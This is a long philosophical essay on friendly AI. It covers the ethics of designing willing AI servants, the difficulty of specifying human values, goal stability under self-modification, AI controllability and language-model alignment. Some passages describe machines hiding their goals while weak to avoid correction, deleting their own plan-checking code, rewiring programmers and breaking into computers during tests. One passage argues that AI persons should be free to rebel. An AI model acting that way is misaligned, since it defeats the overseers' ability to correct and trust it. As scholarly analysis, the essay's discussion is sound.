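We can test the usual reply by applying it to a human. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the state breeds a worker caste called Deltas and gives their babies electric shocks while showing them flowers, so that they will grow up to dislike nature and keep the factories busy. Huxley meant this to appall readers, but it may do so only because electric shocks hurt.

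Petersen's thought experiment in his 2011 chapter *Designing People to Serve* involves no shocks. He imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that can make any kind of person, out of flesh or metal, at the press of a button. Suppose somebody uses it to make Dora, a flesh-and-blood woman who enjoys washing and folding clothes as much as other people enjoy a good dinner.

Petersen defends creating Dora through a series of small steps. He starts with a machine that has a button for combining a couple's DNA to produce an ordinary baby, which seems no worse than IVF. The next button produces a child who likes vegetables and is unusually fond of mathematics. Parents already try to encourage these tastes in other ways, so it is hard to see why the button would be wrong. Another produces someone who likes nothing better than making other people happy. Natural selection might produce such people in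 the distant future, and nobody would call them unfree or think it wrong to give birth to one. The machine could make an exact copy of such a person. Dora differs from these people only in what she loves. If creating her is acceptable, so is creating a robot with the same tastes, because it doesn't matter what she is made of.

Petersen therefore defends robot servants without claiming that robots matter less than humans. He also considers Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody should use a person merely as a means. Dora's employers use her to get clean shirts, but she is pursuing her own ends at the same time. If she ever reasoned herself out of her love of laundry, it would be wrong to make her continue. If people stopped wearing clothes, they would have a duty to give her some dirty ones to wash anyway.

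One objection is that Dora might have had a better life as a sculptor. Petersen answers that the sculptor's button would have produced somebody else, so Dora has not missed anything. This is the nonidentity problem, the difficulty of saying whom an act harms if the supposed victim would not otherwise have existed. Petersen accepts that making the sculptor might be better than making Dora. But if it were wrong to make Dora as well, just because better lives are possible, people would have to stop having children as soon as the machine could make someone happier.

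Each step looks harmless, but the reason for pressing the button changes along the way. Parents who hope for a child who loves mathematics usually want this at least partly for the child's sake, while whoever orders Dora wants clean shirts. Chomanski's *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019) also argues that it is unethical to make obedient servants with human-level intelligence. According to a later summary by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, the paper objects that making them shows the vice of manipulativeness. This objection does not depend on Dora being unhappy or worse off.

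Petersen admits that his conclusion sometimes feels "ethically fishy" to him. He gives the feeling little weight because similar gut reactions have often misled people about others of a different race, religion or sexual orientation. But those reactions made people care too little about outsiders, while this one comes from concern for Dora. Bales points out that instinctive sympathy has also helped bring about many moral improvements.

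### Borrowed desires

Bales argues that willing servants lack autonomy, by which he means being appropriately self-governing. His first reason is that their desires derive from other people's. The servant wants to vacuum because somebody wants a clean room, and to drive because somebody wants to be elsewhere. He compares it to a wife in an example by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. The servant seems even less self-governing than she is, because she presumably still has some wishes of her own and it has none.

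This reason doesn't apply to Dora, who loves laundry for its own sake and would still love it if nobody cared about clean shirts. Bales agrees that borrowed desires are a problem only for a being whose goal is to serve. A friendly AI that followed CEV is therefore more vulnerable to this criticism than a robot launderer like Dora.

His other reason concerns where the desires came from, and it applies to Dora too. He uses an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a hard-working graduate student and Beth is not, so the dean hypnotises Beth to make her just like Ann. The two now have much the same psychology, but Ann is autonomous while Beth has lost much of her autonomy. If a person's history can make this difference, Petersen's point about exact copies fails, since a copy of a free person might not be free.

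Petersen could reply that the dean overrode a personality Beth already had, whereas Dora had none to override. He suspects that people who object to designed desires are confusing them with brainwashing. Bales thinks that such influence is illegitimate because it disrespects someone's agency, and that creators show the same disrespect when they design a new being's whole life around their own wishes. We can't use the example of Ann and Beth to settle the disagreement, because Beth suffers both the disrespect and the loss of her old self.

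Bales has better examples against the idea that an act must be harmless if it makes nobody worse off. Suppose a husband changes his wife's dinner order to something healthier while she is in the restroom. She may be no worse off, but he has still done something wrong. In a case by Gregory Kavka, a couple have a child only in order to sell it into slavery. Even if the child would rather be a slave than never have existed, the couple have acted terribly.

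These examples show that Petersen cannot defend Dora's makers just by saying that she would not otherwise exist. They do not show that she lacks autonomy, because Dora wants to do the laundry, whereas the woman in the restaurant wanted her original order and the child would presumably like to be free. Anyone who thinks Dora has been wronged must believe that her makers' purpose counts against them even though she shares it.

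Petersen also mentions Labradors, which people have bred to enjoy fetching. Few think this wrongs the dogs. Bales replies that Labradors have plenty of other interests, and that many want to keep fetching long after their owners have had enough. His answer suggests a compromise. On one of the theories he considers, people could make an AI that served them to some extent without impairing its autonomy, provided that it also had a wide range of other desires and could give many of them up. This design might suit a household robot, but supporters of friendly AI fear independent desires in a superintelligence.

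Bales admits that he may be treating machines too much like people, and that autonomy may matter to humans only because of something peculiar to human psychology or culture. He doubts this, because he thinks any sophisticated agent deserves respect as an agent.

### Self-respect and the freedom to rebel

In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Schwitzgebel and Garza proposed rules for designing any AI that deserves as much moral consideration as a human. Under these rules, its makers should give it a proper appreciation of its own worth and the freedom to explore values other than those they would choose for it. Schwitzgebel and Garza were particularly worried that companies would make servants that cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their owners' benefit.

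*Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) gives the example of a humanlike AI that destroys itself to test the temperature of a can of soda. A subtler example is Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara is an "Artificial Friend" who devotes herself to a disabled girl and ends up in a junkyard, contentedly remembering her years of service. Schwitzgebel calls creating such a person "a beautiful, pleasant atrocity", because Klara is intelligent enough to see that she matters as much as the girl does but lacks the emotional capacity to value herself accordingly.

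One of his arguments is that it would be odd to respect every person except yourself. If you saw a train full of passengers in a mirror, thought they all deserved respect, and then noticed that one of them was you, it would be strange to decide that this passenger alone did not deserve it.

This is a good argument that Klara should count her own interests. It does not show that someone who did so would refuse to serve, and Schwitzgebel does not claim this. He mentions Cam, who has cleared up after students in his university's cafeteria since graduating there in the 1980s and enjoys the work. Cam can do this without treating his own interests as less important than anyone else's, but Schwitzgebel thinks a person built to high standards of safety and alignment could not.

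He also accepts that a classical utilitarian, who cares only about pleasure and suffering, would probably approve of a world full of delighted slaves. Schwitzgebel and Garza had proposed that, since nobody knows which moral theory is right, AI makers should avoid doing anything that is heinous under a widely respected theory. A utilitarian with some doubts might still accept this principle.

All this conflicts with making the machine safe. Schwitzgebel defines a safe AI as one that people can rely on not to act against human interests, and thinks a self-respecting person should be ready to rebel, even violently, if others oppress it badly enough. He holds this view even though he takes the danger of human extinction from advanced AI seriously. But a superintelligence would have to judge for itself whether people were oppressing it, and if it rebelled, it would probably win.

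The conflict is smaller if safety is defined less strictly. A good neighbour acts against your interests when she outbids you for a house, but you can still rely on her not to kill you for it. A machine might have the same self-respect and the same firm aversion to killing. Yudkowsky's early version of friendliness leaves some room for this because it covered all sentient beings, which would include a sentient machine. CEV leaves less room because it would at first include only humans.

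The freedom to explore other values is harder to reconcile with friendly AI. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that a humanlike AI should have a long period of development, similar to childhood, when it could reject its makers' values before starting a job. Bostrom hoped that a superintelligence would never give up its friendly top goal. Rejecting those values would be more dangerous in a superintelligence than in a human teenager, because a superintelligence could have the rest of the world at its mercy.

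Calling AIs children, as Moravec did with his "mind children", does not avoid this problem. Bales suspects that designing a being's goals can be compatible with its autonomy if its makers have its own flourishing in mind and leave it substantial freedom to decide how to pursue that flourishing. Good parents do roughly this, but the makers of a friendly AI would be thinking mainly about everyone else's flourishing, and they would have good reason to if a mistake could kill everyone.

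### Servants that are not persons

The simplest way to avoid this problem is to build machines without moral status. Bryson (2010), in *Robots should be slaves*, argued that a robot can be a servant without being a person. By "slaves" she meant servants that people own, not enslaved persons, and she thought having servants was good as long as nobody was dehumanised.

Supporters of friendly AI can take this route because a friendly AI doesn't have to be sentient. If Yudkowsky and Soares guess correctly that a superintelligence would not need consciousness, it might have excellent goals and serve humanity forever without anyone being enslaved.

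Nobody knows how to tell whether a machine has moral status, and Schwitzgebel does not expect anyone to settle that, or what gives a being moral status, within twenty years. He thinks even a century is optimistic. This uncertainty makes a servant like Klara tempting, because her owners can reason that nobody can wrong her if she is not conscious and that she is delighted if she is. They then never have to find out which is true. Their reasoning depends on the usual but disputed reply that servitude wrongs a servant only if it frustrates her desires.

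Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend that people avoid creating any AI if it is unclear whether it would deserve humanlike consideration. Otherwise, a firefighter might have to choose between saving five humans and saving six robots without knowing whether the robots are conscious. He could let five people die to save unconscious machines, or leave behind six robots that turn out to be persons.

They thought this policy would be acceptable because nothing too horrible was likely to happen if people did not create humanlike AI. The deaths that Bostrom attributed to delay are a reason to question that, if nothing but a humanlike AI could prevent them. The policy would still allow any machine that clearly had no such claim, and those machines might be enough for many medical purposes. A superintelligence would be much harder to classify, so people who followed the policy might have to wait a very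 long time to build one.

### Machines that behave like friends

Some philosophers use "friendly AI" in a much more modest sense, to mean a machine that behaves like a friend to its user. They are thinking of assistants and companions such as CIMON, a talking robot on the International Space Station. In 2018 a German astronaut asked CIMON to play his favourite song and then could not get it to stop. The robot accused him of being mean and asked whether he didn't like being there with it.

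The philosophers who use the term this way assume that such machines have no moral status, so they worry about the owners instead. An owner used to giving orders to an electronic slave may start to treat other people the same way. The owner also misses chances to practise patience and generosity, which Aristotle thought people acquire by exercising them.

Aristotle distinguished friendships based on mutual admiration of character, on pleasure and on usefulness. Machines like CIMON cannot admire anyone, so they cannot form the first kind, but they can copy some features of the other two. Such a machine might suggest taking the bus on a wet morning, object when its user is about to post a lie, or stop him from driving home drunk, even if this meant hurting him slightly, whereas a slavish machine would let him do as he liked.

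It is unclear how much good this would do. A kind adult probably won't become cruel because a machine obeys him, and a cruel one may be even nastier to a machine because he thinks it can't feel anything. Children's characters are less settled, but a child who knows that his babysitter is a machine may learn that rudeness has no consequences, even if the machine is friendly. People would also get less practice at caring for children and the elderly if machines looked after them. And users may take a machine's moral advice more seriously if they believe that it has a mind like theirs.

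Petersen considered a similar worry about designed servants. He pointed out that people don't usually assume everyone likes haggis just because some people do, so they could probably learn that some persons love laundry and others don't. This answers the fear that people will form false beliefs about what others enjoy, but it doesn't address habits, since a man can know that his wife is not a robot and still speak to her as if she were.

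Neither kind of friendly AI is simply obedient. The machine that won't let a drunk man drive resembles a genie that refuses Fred's dangerous wish. But a companion only has to behave like a friend, and its owner can switch it off if it stops doing so. Friendly behavior and an off switch would not be enough for a superintelligence, as Yudkowsky's example of the tiny smiley faces shows.

Bostrom also appealed to friendship when he compared a superintelligence that keeps its friendly goal to a friend who would not choose to become your enemy. One objection is that the comparison conflates being friendly with being a friend. A friendly waiter is kind, but a friend is attached to you by affection and loyalty. The waiter may be rude next year without betraying anyone. It is also unclear what it would mean for a computer to be attached in this way to an entire species.

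The objection is right about the word, but Bostrom's argument depends on the machine's top goal, not on whether it feels affection. The waiter is a poor comparison because kindness to customers is probably not his top goal.

People can also end their friendships. Someone whose friend treats him badly for long enough will eventually stop seeing that friend, and most people would think less of him if he didn't. Bostrom's superintelligence would stay friendly however people treated it, much as Bales's willing servant is free to leave but never will. Its makers should want this if the machine has no moral status, but if it is a person, they have made someone who cannot stand up for herself, which is Schwitzgebel's complaint about Klara.

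## Whether friendliness can be specified and kept

People will have to decide how to treat a friendly superintelligence only if someone can build one. Some critics think that people could never say precisely enough what they want, or that a machine that rewrites itself would not keep the goals they gave it. Others think the task is much easier than Yudkowsky and Bostrom supposed, because a machine that thinks well enough to be dangerous would not think the way their examples require.

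### Wishes that go wrong

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for satisfying a stated goal in a way that turns out badly for the people who stated it. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, quotes two of his examples. A machine given the goal "make us smile" could paralyse everyone's facial muscles into a constant beaming smile, and one given the goal "make us happy" could put electrodes into the pleasure centres of its makers' brains.

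Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* examines the remedy of adding exceptions, using an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. A man in a wheelchair uses the pump to try to save his elderly mother, who is trapped in a burning building. The pump does not understand English, so he shows it a photograph of her and sets it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body into the air.

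If he forbids explosions, she may fall out of a second-floor window and break her neck. He could forbid that too, but he also cares whether she is burned or traumatised. He would accept the death of the family dog if that were needed to save her, though he would rather the dog lived. He would not want another person to die in her place, except perhaps a convicted murderer. Yudkowsky concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

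A human rescuer doesn't need this list, because it would never occur to him to blow up the building. The pump searches every route to the outcome, including the ones that people reject without noticing. A weaker device that could only unlock doors and phone the fire brigade would probably do no harm, even with the man's crude wish, so the conclusion applies to machines with a very wide choice of actions.

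The pump also has no mind, and Yudkowsky pointed out in a note added in May 2024 that the example was not about an AI. He was using it to show how much information it takes to describe what people value, and therefore how much somebody must get into a machine's goals. He said he had never meant to suggest that a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand.

### Loosemore's objection

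A superintelligence, unlike the pump, would know what the man meant. Richard Loosemore, then at Wells College, thought this made the disaster stories incoherent. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) discusses a MIRI document in which a machine programmed to maximise human happiness finds it easiest to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, and Loosemore found it odd to call a machine with the same idea superintelligent.

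Loosemore imagined the programmers objecting to the machine's plan by reminding it that its reasoning can go wrong and that this plan is a perfect example. The machine should already know that it is fallible, because its abstract concepts are vague, its probabilities may be mistaken, and it has to stop searching for better answers when it runs out of time. Yet the story works only if the machine replies "I don't care" and carries on as though its conclusion could not be wrong. He called this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He thought no coherent system could both know that it makes mistakes and behave as if it didn't.

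Loosemore blamed the assumption on a particular kind of design, in which the machine reasons with explicit statements about the world and tries to maximise a number. His alternative was a "swarm relaxation" system, in which many simple parts keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. Its motives would depend on a great deal of context, and no single badly worded goal could ruin everything. He said that nobody had built a machine of the first kind that came close to human intelligence, while the world's roughly seven billion people were all systems of the second kind.

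Defenders of the stories reply that a machine can understand a wish without caring about it. The programmers' protest will change the machine's plan if its goal is to do what they meant. But if its goal is to maximise some quantity that people in jars have plenty of, it can recognise that they meant something else and consistently carry on. Humans, even biologists who understand evolution best, use contraceptives. Agar mentions that natural selection made sex pleasurable because this led people to reproduce, and that people responded by inventing contraception.

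Which side is right depends on the form of the goal. If the programmers tell the machine in English to make people happy, and it is designed to follow their instructions, the jars are its interpretation of what they said. Loosemore is right that a good interpreter would reject that interpretation. But if the programmers give the machine a formula for happiness and make it maximise the result, it has no instruction to interpret.

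The programmers could add code that makes the machine check its plans with them. Yudkowsky thought this an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine that wanted satisfied programmers might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to check before acting would rewire anybody before asking. This is a fair question if checking is a strict rule that covers every action, but Yudkowsky was describing a preference for satisfied programmers, which the machine weighs against its other preferences. Anyone who writes the strict rule must decide what counts as an action and what counts as honestly asking.

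Loosemore expected even a badly designed machine to notice the contradiction in its design and turn itself into a safer kind of system. He gave no good reason to expect this. If the machine's goal conflicts with the code that checks its plans, the machine could also end the conflict by deleting the checks.

### Tanks and smiling faces

Hibbard had proposed that programmers show a machine many examples of happiness and let it learn, instead of writing a formula. Yudkowsky thought this would fail, and compared it to a well-known story about a neural network, a program that learns to sort things from labelled examples. In the usual version, the army trains a network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It does very well, but then somebody notices that all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather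 rather than tanks.

Yudkowsky admitted in a note to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that the story may be apocryphal, since he could not find a first-hand report. The philosopher Colin Allen, whose comments follow the chapter, remembered hearing it more than 25 years earlier and thought that repeating it "hardly enlightens". The story illustrates the problem even if it isn't true. A set of examples usually fits several rules, and the machine may learn one that its teachers did not intend.

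Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning with one simple kind of neural network. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries different actions and learns which ones bring more reward. This framework separates the machine's motives from its means of achieving them, and does not specify how the machine should recognise a happy face. Hibbard added that even simple networks can learn to tell a human face from a tiny drawing of one.

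He had also revised his plan by then. His first version would have built recognition of human expressions into the machine. In the 2004 version, people's expressions of agreement would train the machine to recognise happiness, and the happiness it recognised would then serve as the reward for its actions.

Yudkowsky answered that he could cite a general problem with learning from examples and rewards because Hibbard proposed, in general, to use them. Otherwise, he argued, Hibbard could always claim that some other algorithm avoided the problem, without saying how. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had shown only that some primitive systems fail, not that there was a general problem.

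Yudkowsky and Hibbard had been arguing since 2003, when Yudkowsky said that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's reinforcement architecture because it was "invariably fatal". Hibbard (2003) replied that prohibiting reinforcement learning "would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence". Both were exaggerating. One bad network cannot show that every machine that learns from rewards will kill people, and engineers have built capable machines, such as chess computers, without reinforcement learning.

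Yudkowsky later gave a better argument, which Loosemore quotes at length. Even a million training pictures would probably include no molecular smiley faces, because nobody has ever seen one. The simplest rule that fits all the pictures might therefore count molecular smiley faces as smiles. Even if the machine learned to reject every drawing and doll, it would still try to produce as many smiling human faces as possible, and it might fill the galaxy with real faces, which would be no better.

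Hibbard's confidence in better recognition addresses only the first part of this. His revised plan does better on the second, because a machine could fill the galaxy with faces without creating happiness. But the plan relies on people's expressions of agreement to teach the machine what happiness is, and a powerful machine could learn to produce those expressions by frightening or drugging people.

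Allen complained that Yudkowsky's warnings were as little help to engineers as "buy low, sell high" is to a stockbroker. He thought the risks would depend on how people reached superintelligence. A machine that reasons explicitly would probably fail differently from one that learns implicitly, and one developed from self-driving cars would probably fail differently from one developed from military robots. The smiley faces show one way a machine could go wrong, but not how likely that is in the machine an engineer is building.

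### Keeping a goal through self-modification

Even if a machine's makers give it exactly the right goal, that goal has to survive as the machine rewrites itself. The makers hope it will, but everything else about the machine may have changed by its thousandth version.

Bostrom thought the goal would last, because the machine would judge every change by the goal it already had. For example, a machine whose goal is to save lives might choose between two designs for its successor. The first has the same goal, and the machine expects it to save a million people. The second is twice as capable, but its goal is to collect stamps, and it would save perhaps a thousand people by accident. The machine would build the first because it would save more lives, however many stamps the second would collect.

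Blake, Stahl and Fairweather argued in *Robot Ethics* that a machine that can change its own programming might pursue some of its goals by changing others. If the machine is really alien to us, they wrote, many of its goals might conflict with an artificial instruction to feel sympathy for humanity, and it would probably discard that instruction first. They recommended building machines with a social nature similar to ours and treating them as equals, though they admitted this would not guarantee good behaviour.

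They assume that a machine has a nature apart from the goals its makers give it, which Yudkowsky would deny. But their objection doesn't depend on this assumption. If friendliness is only one of a machine's goals, the others may sometimes be easier to achieve without it. Bostrom hoped to avoid this problem by making friendliness the top goal.

A machine that wants to keep its goal may also fail to do so. The life-saving machine could misjudge what a new design would do and choose the wrong one. To rule this out, it would have to prove that its successor will serve the goal. People can do this for very simple programs. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that plays noughts and crosses, which engineers can check completely because the game has few positions. A superintelligence's successor would be much harder to check, because it would act in the whole world and be cleverer than the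 machine checking it. The old machine would have little need to build a successor if it could already work out everything that successor would do.

The proof must therefore cover actions that nobody has predicted, and two results in mathematical logic show why this is difficult. By Rice's theorem, published in 1953, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A machine therefore cannot have a test for friendliness that is correct for every program, but it could still choose a successor from among the programs it can check.

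The other result, Löb's theorem, concerns whether a machine can trust its successor. Suppose the machine acts only when it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe, and its planned successor would follow the same rule with the same axioms. One way to show that building the successor is safe would be to prove that any action the successor proves safe is in fact safe. Because the two share axioms, this amounts to the machine proving that its own proofs can be trusted. Löb's theorem implies that no consistent system powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove this about itself in general. The machine could give the successor weaker axioms that it can prove trustworthy, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

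These are obstacles to a certain kind of proof, which a machine might not need. Mathematicians rely on arithmetic although arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A machine could similarly accept strong evidence that its successor was safe, though it would be taking a small risk each time.

### Perpetual motion and perpetual safety

Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee the safety of software that goes on learning and rewriting its own code indefinitely. In a passage that Truthdig quotes, he says that ensuring every new version is as safe as the last would require a "perpetual safety device", which he compares to a perpetual motion machine. Torres found this argument compelling.

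The comparison with perpetual motion machines is an analogy, not a proof. Physicists reject perpetual motion because such machines would violate well-tested laws, such as the conservation of energy. No known law requires a program's goals to degrade as the program changes. A computer can copy a line of text a billion times without altering a letter, though preserving a goal is much harder when everything around it is changing.

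The analogy with perpetual motion draws attention to how small risks accumulate. Suppose each rewrite has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the machine's goals. After 10,000 rewrites, the chance that the goals have survived is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and further rewrites push it towards zero. But if the first rewrite carries a 1 per cent risk, and each version checks its successor so much better that the risk halves every time, the total risk never exceeds 2 per cent. Whether safety can last depends on which case is closer to the truth, and the analogy provides no evidence either way.

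*On Controllability of AI* is more ambitious. In it, Yampolskiy borrows Yudkowsky's distinction between "impossible" meaning that somebody has a mathematical proof from stated axioms and "impossible" meaning only "I can't see any way to do that". He says he is concerned with the first sense and promises proofs where possible. Yudkowsky had warned that proving friendly AI impossible would require ruling out every possible design for a mind, including human minds, some of which are nice and wish they were nicer. The remark about perpetual motion includes no axioms, so at most it makes impossibility in the first sense seem plausible.

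Yampolskiy also complains that researchers are working on control before anyone has shown that it is possible, even in principle, whereas computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before they try to solve it. That is a good reason to look for a proof that control is possible, but the lack of one does not show that control is impossible.

Yampolskiy's standard is also very strict. He writes that for dangers to humanity's existence "there is no such thing as partial safety", so he would count a superintelligence that was 99.9 per cent likely to stay friendly as a failure. Bostrom, who weighed the risk of launching a superintelligence against the deaths caused by delay, would probably have welcomed it. Yampolskiy may well be right that nobody can give an absolute guarantee, but people willing to accept some risk would still want to know how large it is.

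### Agar and the clumsy machines

Agar, a philosopher at Victoria University of Wellington, thought that Bostrom had made the problem look hopeless by starting at the wrong end. Bostrom took the part of a fully grown superintelligence and showed how it could defeat every human attempt to control it. Agar distinguished two claims that such stories might support:

- Progress in AI is likely to produce a superintelligence that will form the goal of making humanity extinct, and people will probably be unable to stop it.
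- If a superintelligence forms that goal, people will probably be unable to stop it.

Agar accepted the second claim but rejected the first, and only the first is a reason to delay research. The distinction is a good one, because a tiger loose in a kindergarten would put the children in terrible danger, but this does not show that a tiger is likely to escape. Agar's first claim is narrower than Bostrom's worry, though. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips might kill people for their atoms without having extinction as a goal in itself. Agar therefore needs to show that machines are unlikely to acquire any goal that would lead them to kill people.

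He argues that machines will become agents gradually. Chess proved easier for computers than the practical things people do without thinking. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee, which means finding the coffee machine and working out what the buttons do. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a visit there, and after the quiz somebody switched it off while the human contestants went on to do other things.

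Agar called such machines clumsy agents and expected people to notice when one had a bad goal. A floor-cleaning robot that rams people is easy to spot and fix. A machine that studies the causes of cancer might decide to give people cancer, but to succeed it would also need to know how they would react when it suddenly started recommending tobacco and sunbeds. Agar expected programmers to correct such faults while the machines were still weak, as parents correct a child, except that programmers could also rewrite the code. As the machines grew more capable, they would also keep one another in check.

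For these reasons, Agar compared the control problem to building a better car battery. The best electric car of 2015 could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Nobody knew how to make a battery that would last for 600 kilometres, but everyone had a good idea where the answer would come from. He contrasted this with building cages for a live Tyrannosaurus brought back by time machine, which he thought nobody should start doing.

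In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reject the idea that people can rely on correcting AI systems as they go along. Nobody knows how quickly AI will advance or how a system might fail, so waiting for problems to appear will eventually stop working. They compare waiting to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already on fire.

Correction may also teach a machine to hide its goals. A floor-cleaning robot can't hide what it is doing. But a more sophisticated machine, like Yudkowsky's AI with the reward button, might behave well only while it was weak, to keep its programmers from changing its goals. Agar's gradual path is therefore safe only if machines reveal their bad goals before they learn to conceal them. He had some reason to expect this, because successful concealment requires practical knowledge that clumsy agents lack, although they will eventually acquire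 it.

Watson is no longer a good guide to what computers can do. By 2026, AI agents could spend hours planning and carrying out software projects, and would have had little trouble with a trip to Christchurch. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

Some of this fits Agar's account. The ability to act has increased gradually, and people discovered these failures while they could still do something about them, which is the kind of second chance he predicted. But a machine that breaks into a company's computers is not clumsy in the way Watson was.

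Repairs are also harder than Agar imagined. He expected programmers to "rewrite any offending lines of code", but a modern neural network stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, and a programmer can read them all without knowing which to change. Developers usually train the model further instead, then test whether the correction carries over to situations it was not trained on.

People can read too much into such incidents. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) opens with the historian Yuval Noah Harari telling a television audience how GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, went to a website where it could hire a human to solve a visual puzzle for it. The essay argues that tales of AI developing a will to survive "say more about us than they do about language models". It may be right about the will to survive, but a break-in does the same damage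 whether or not the machine has one, and Agar's argument concerns what machines do and whether people can correct it.

### What language models understand

The friendly AI of 2001 was supposed to begin with a carefully designed system of goals. Developers of today's language models first train a network to predict enormous amounts of human writing, then adjust its behaviour with examples of good answers and judgements about which of two answers is better. Some also write down principles and have a model use them to judge answers. This approach is closer to Hibbard's plan than to Yudkowsky's.

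It also lets developers avoid saying exactly what they mean by human values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 research papers on the subject and found that most do not define values. They rely heavily on "preferences" instead, which may reduce complicated ideas to a choice between two options. As researchers replace human judges with AI models, people may also lose chances to object to the values the models learn.

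The results have nevertheless been better than the story of the Outcome Pump might suggest. If someone asks a language model how to get his mother out of a burning building, it does not recommend blowing the building up. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that people at MIRI should therefore think alignment is easier than they used to. His point was about producing an explicit function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones, a problem he placed between getting an AI to understand human values and getting it to care about them. He did not claim that people at MIRI had expected a superintelligence to fail to understand human values.

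MIRI's researchers had often described specifying human values as hard. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, which he called "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett thought GPT-4 was already well on the way to solving the problem about as well as an ordinary person could. Anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and read the answer, whereas a machine that merely understood human values might lie or say nothing.

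Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any point since 1996 that it would be hard to get a superintelligence to model such things accurately. He said that getting something into a machine's predictions is straightforward in theory, but getting it into the machine's preferences is hard, and that the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the preferences. Barnett answered that he had explicitly said he was not accusing MIRI of thinking the modeling would be hard. Much of the discussion that followed was about who had said what.

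One participant suggested that the disagreement might be about how long a message is needed to describe human values. If they are very complicated, the message must be long, and a small error could be disastrous. But a programmer can now write a very short message, "ask GPT what is good." A critic responded that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also short, and nobody thinks it solves the alignment problem. Others thought this comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the situation, while a language model could be part of the machine and follow all its reasoning.

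Barnett is right that this is progress. The man in the wheelchair could have used a device that asked a language model about each plan before carrying it out. But the device would search a vast number of plans for the one the model rated highest, and might find a terrible plan that the model had misjudged. This is the same problem as the molecular smiley faces. A judge as good as an average human can assess plans humans would think of, but may not be good enough to assess those devised by something much cleverer. Barnett considered it unreasonable to demand more than human judgement, since Yudkowsky's own essay was about capturing the judgements a person would make.

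It is less clear whether language models care about what they understand. One participant asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. Vojta Kovarik, who thought Barnett had misrepresented MIRI's position, was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences. But he argued that powerful systems need to care robustly, which means having no competing aims, applying people's preferences correctly in new situations, and not breaking down when they pursue those preferences much harder. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make models that users can't trick into ignoring their guardrails, without relying on separate filters.

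This exchange also helps to judge Loosemore's objection. Language models are neural networks, which are more like his swarm systems than the logical machines he criticised, and they usually take context into account. He was right to doubt that the first capable machines would be as literal as Mickey's broom. But he expected machines that interpreted instructions well to be safe, and agents that can explain their instructions correctly have still gone beyond them.

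In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI could act nicely 95 per cent of the time today for many reasons without this leading to a happy ending. To show how little has to be missing for the future to go wrong, they imagine a superintelligence that has almost every human value but no preference for novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day forever. They don't expect this to happen, because anyone who could get everything else right could probably avoid that mistake too.

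A machine needs such complete values only if people let it decide the whole future. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues for AI systems that follow instructions in safe ways, which would leave much more room for error. They would mainly need to firmly reject opportunities to go rogue, and their ideas about the best possible world would matter much less. Someone could build such a machine without knowing whether it valued novelty. But people would have to keep giving it instructions, and it would have to keep accepting them as it became more capable. In 2001, Yudkowsky wanted a friendly AI to do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong, which a machine that only follows instructions safely would not do.
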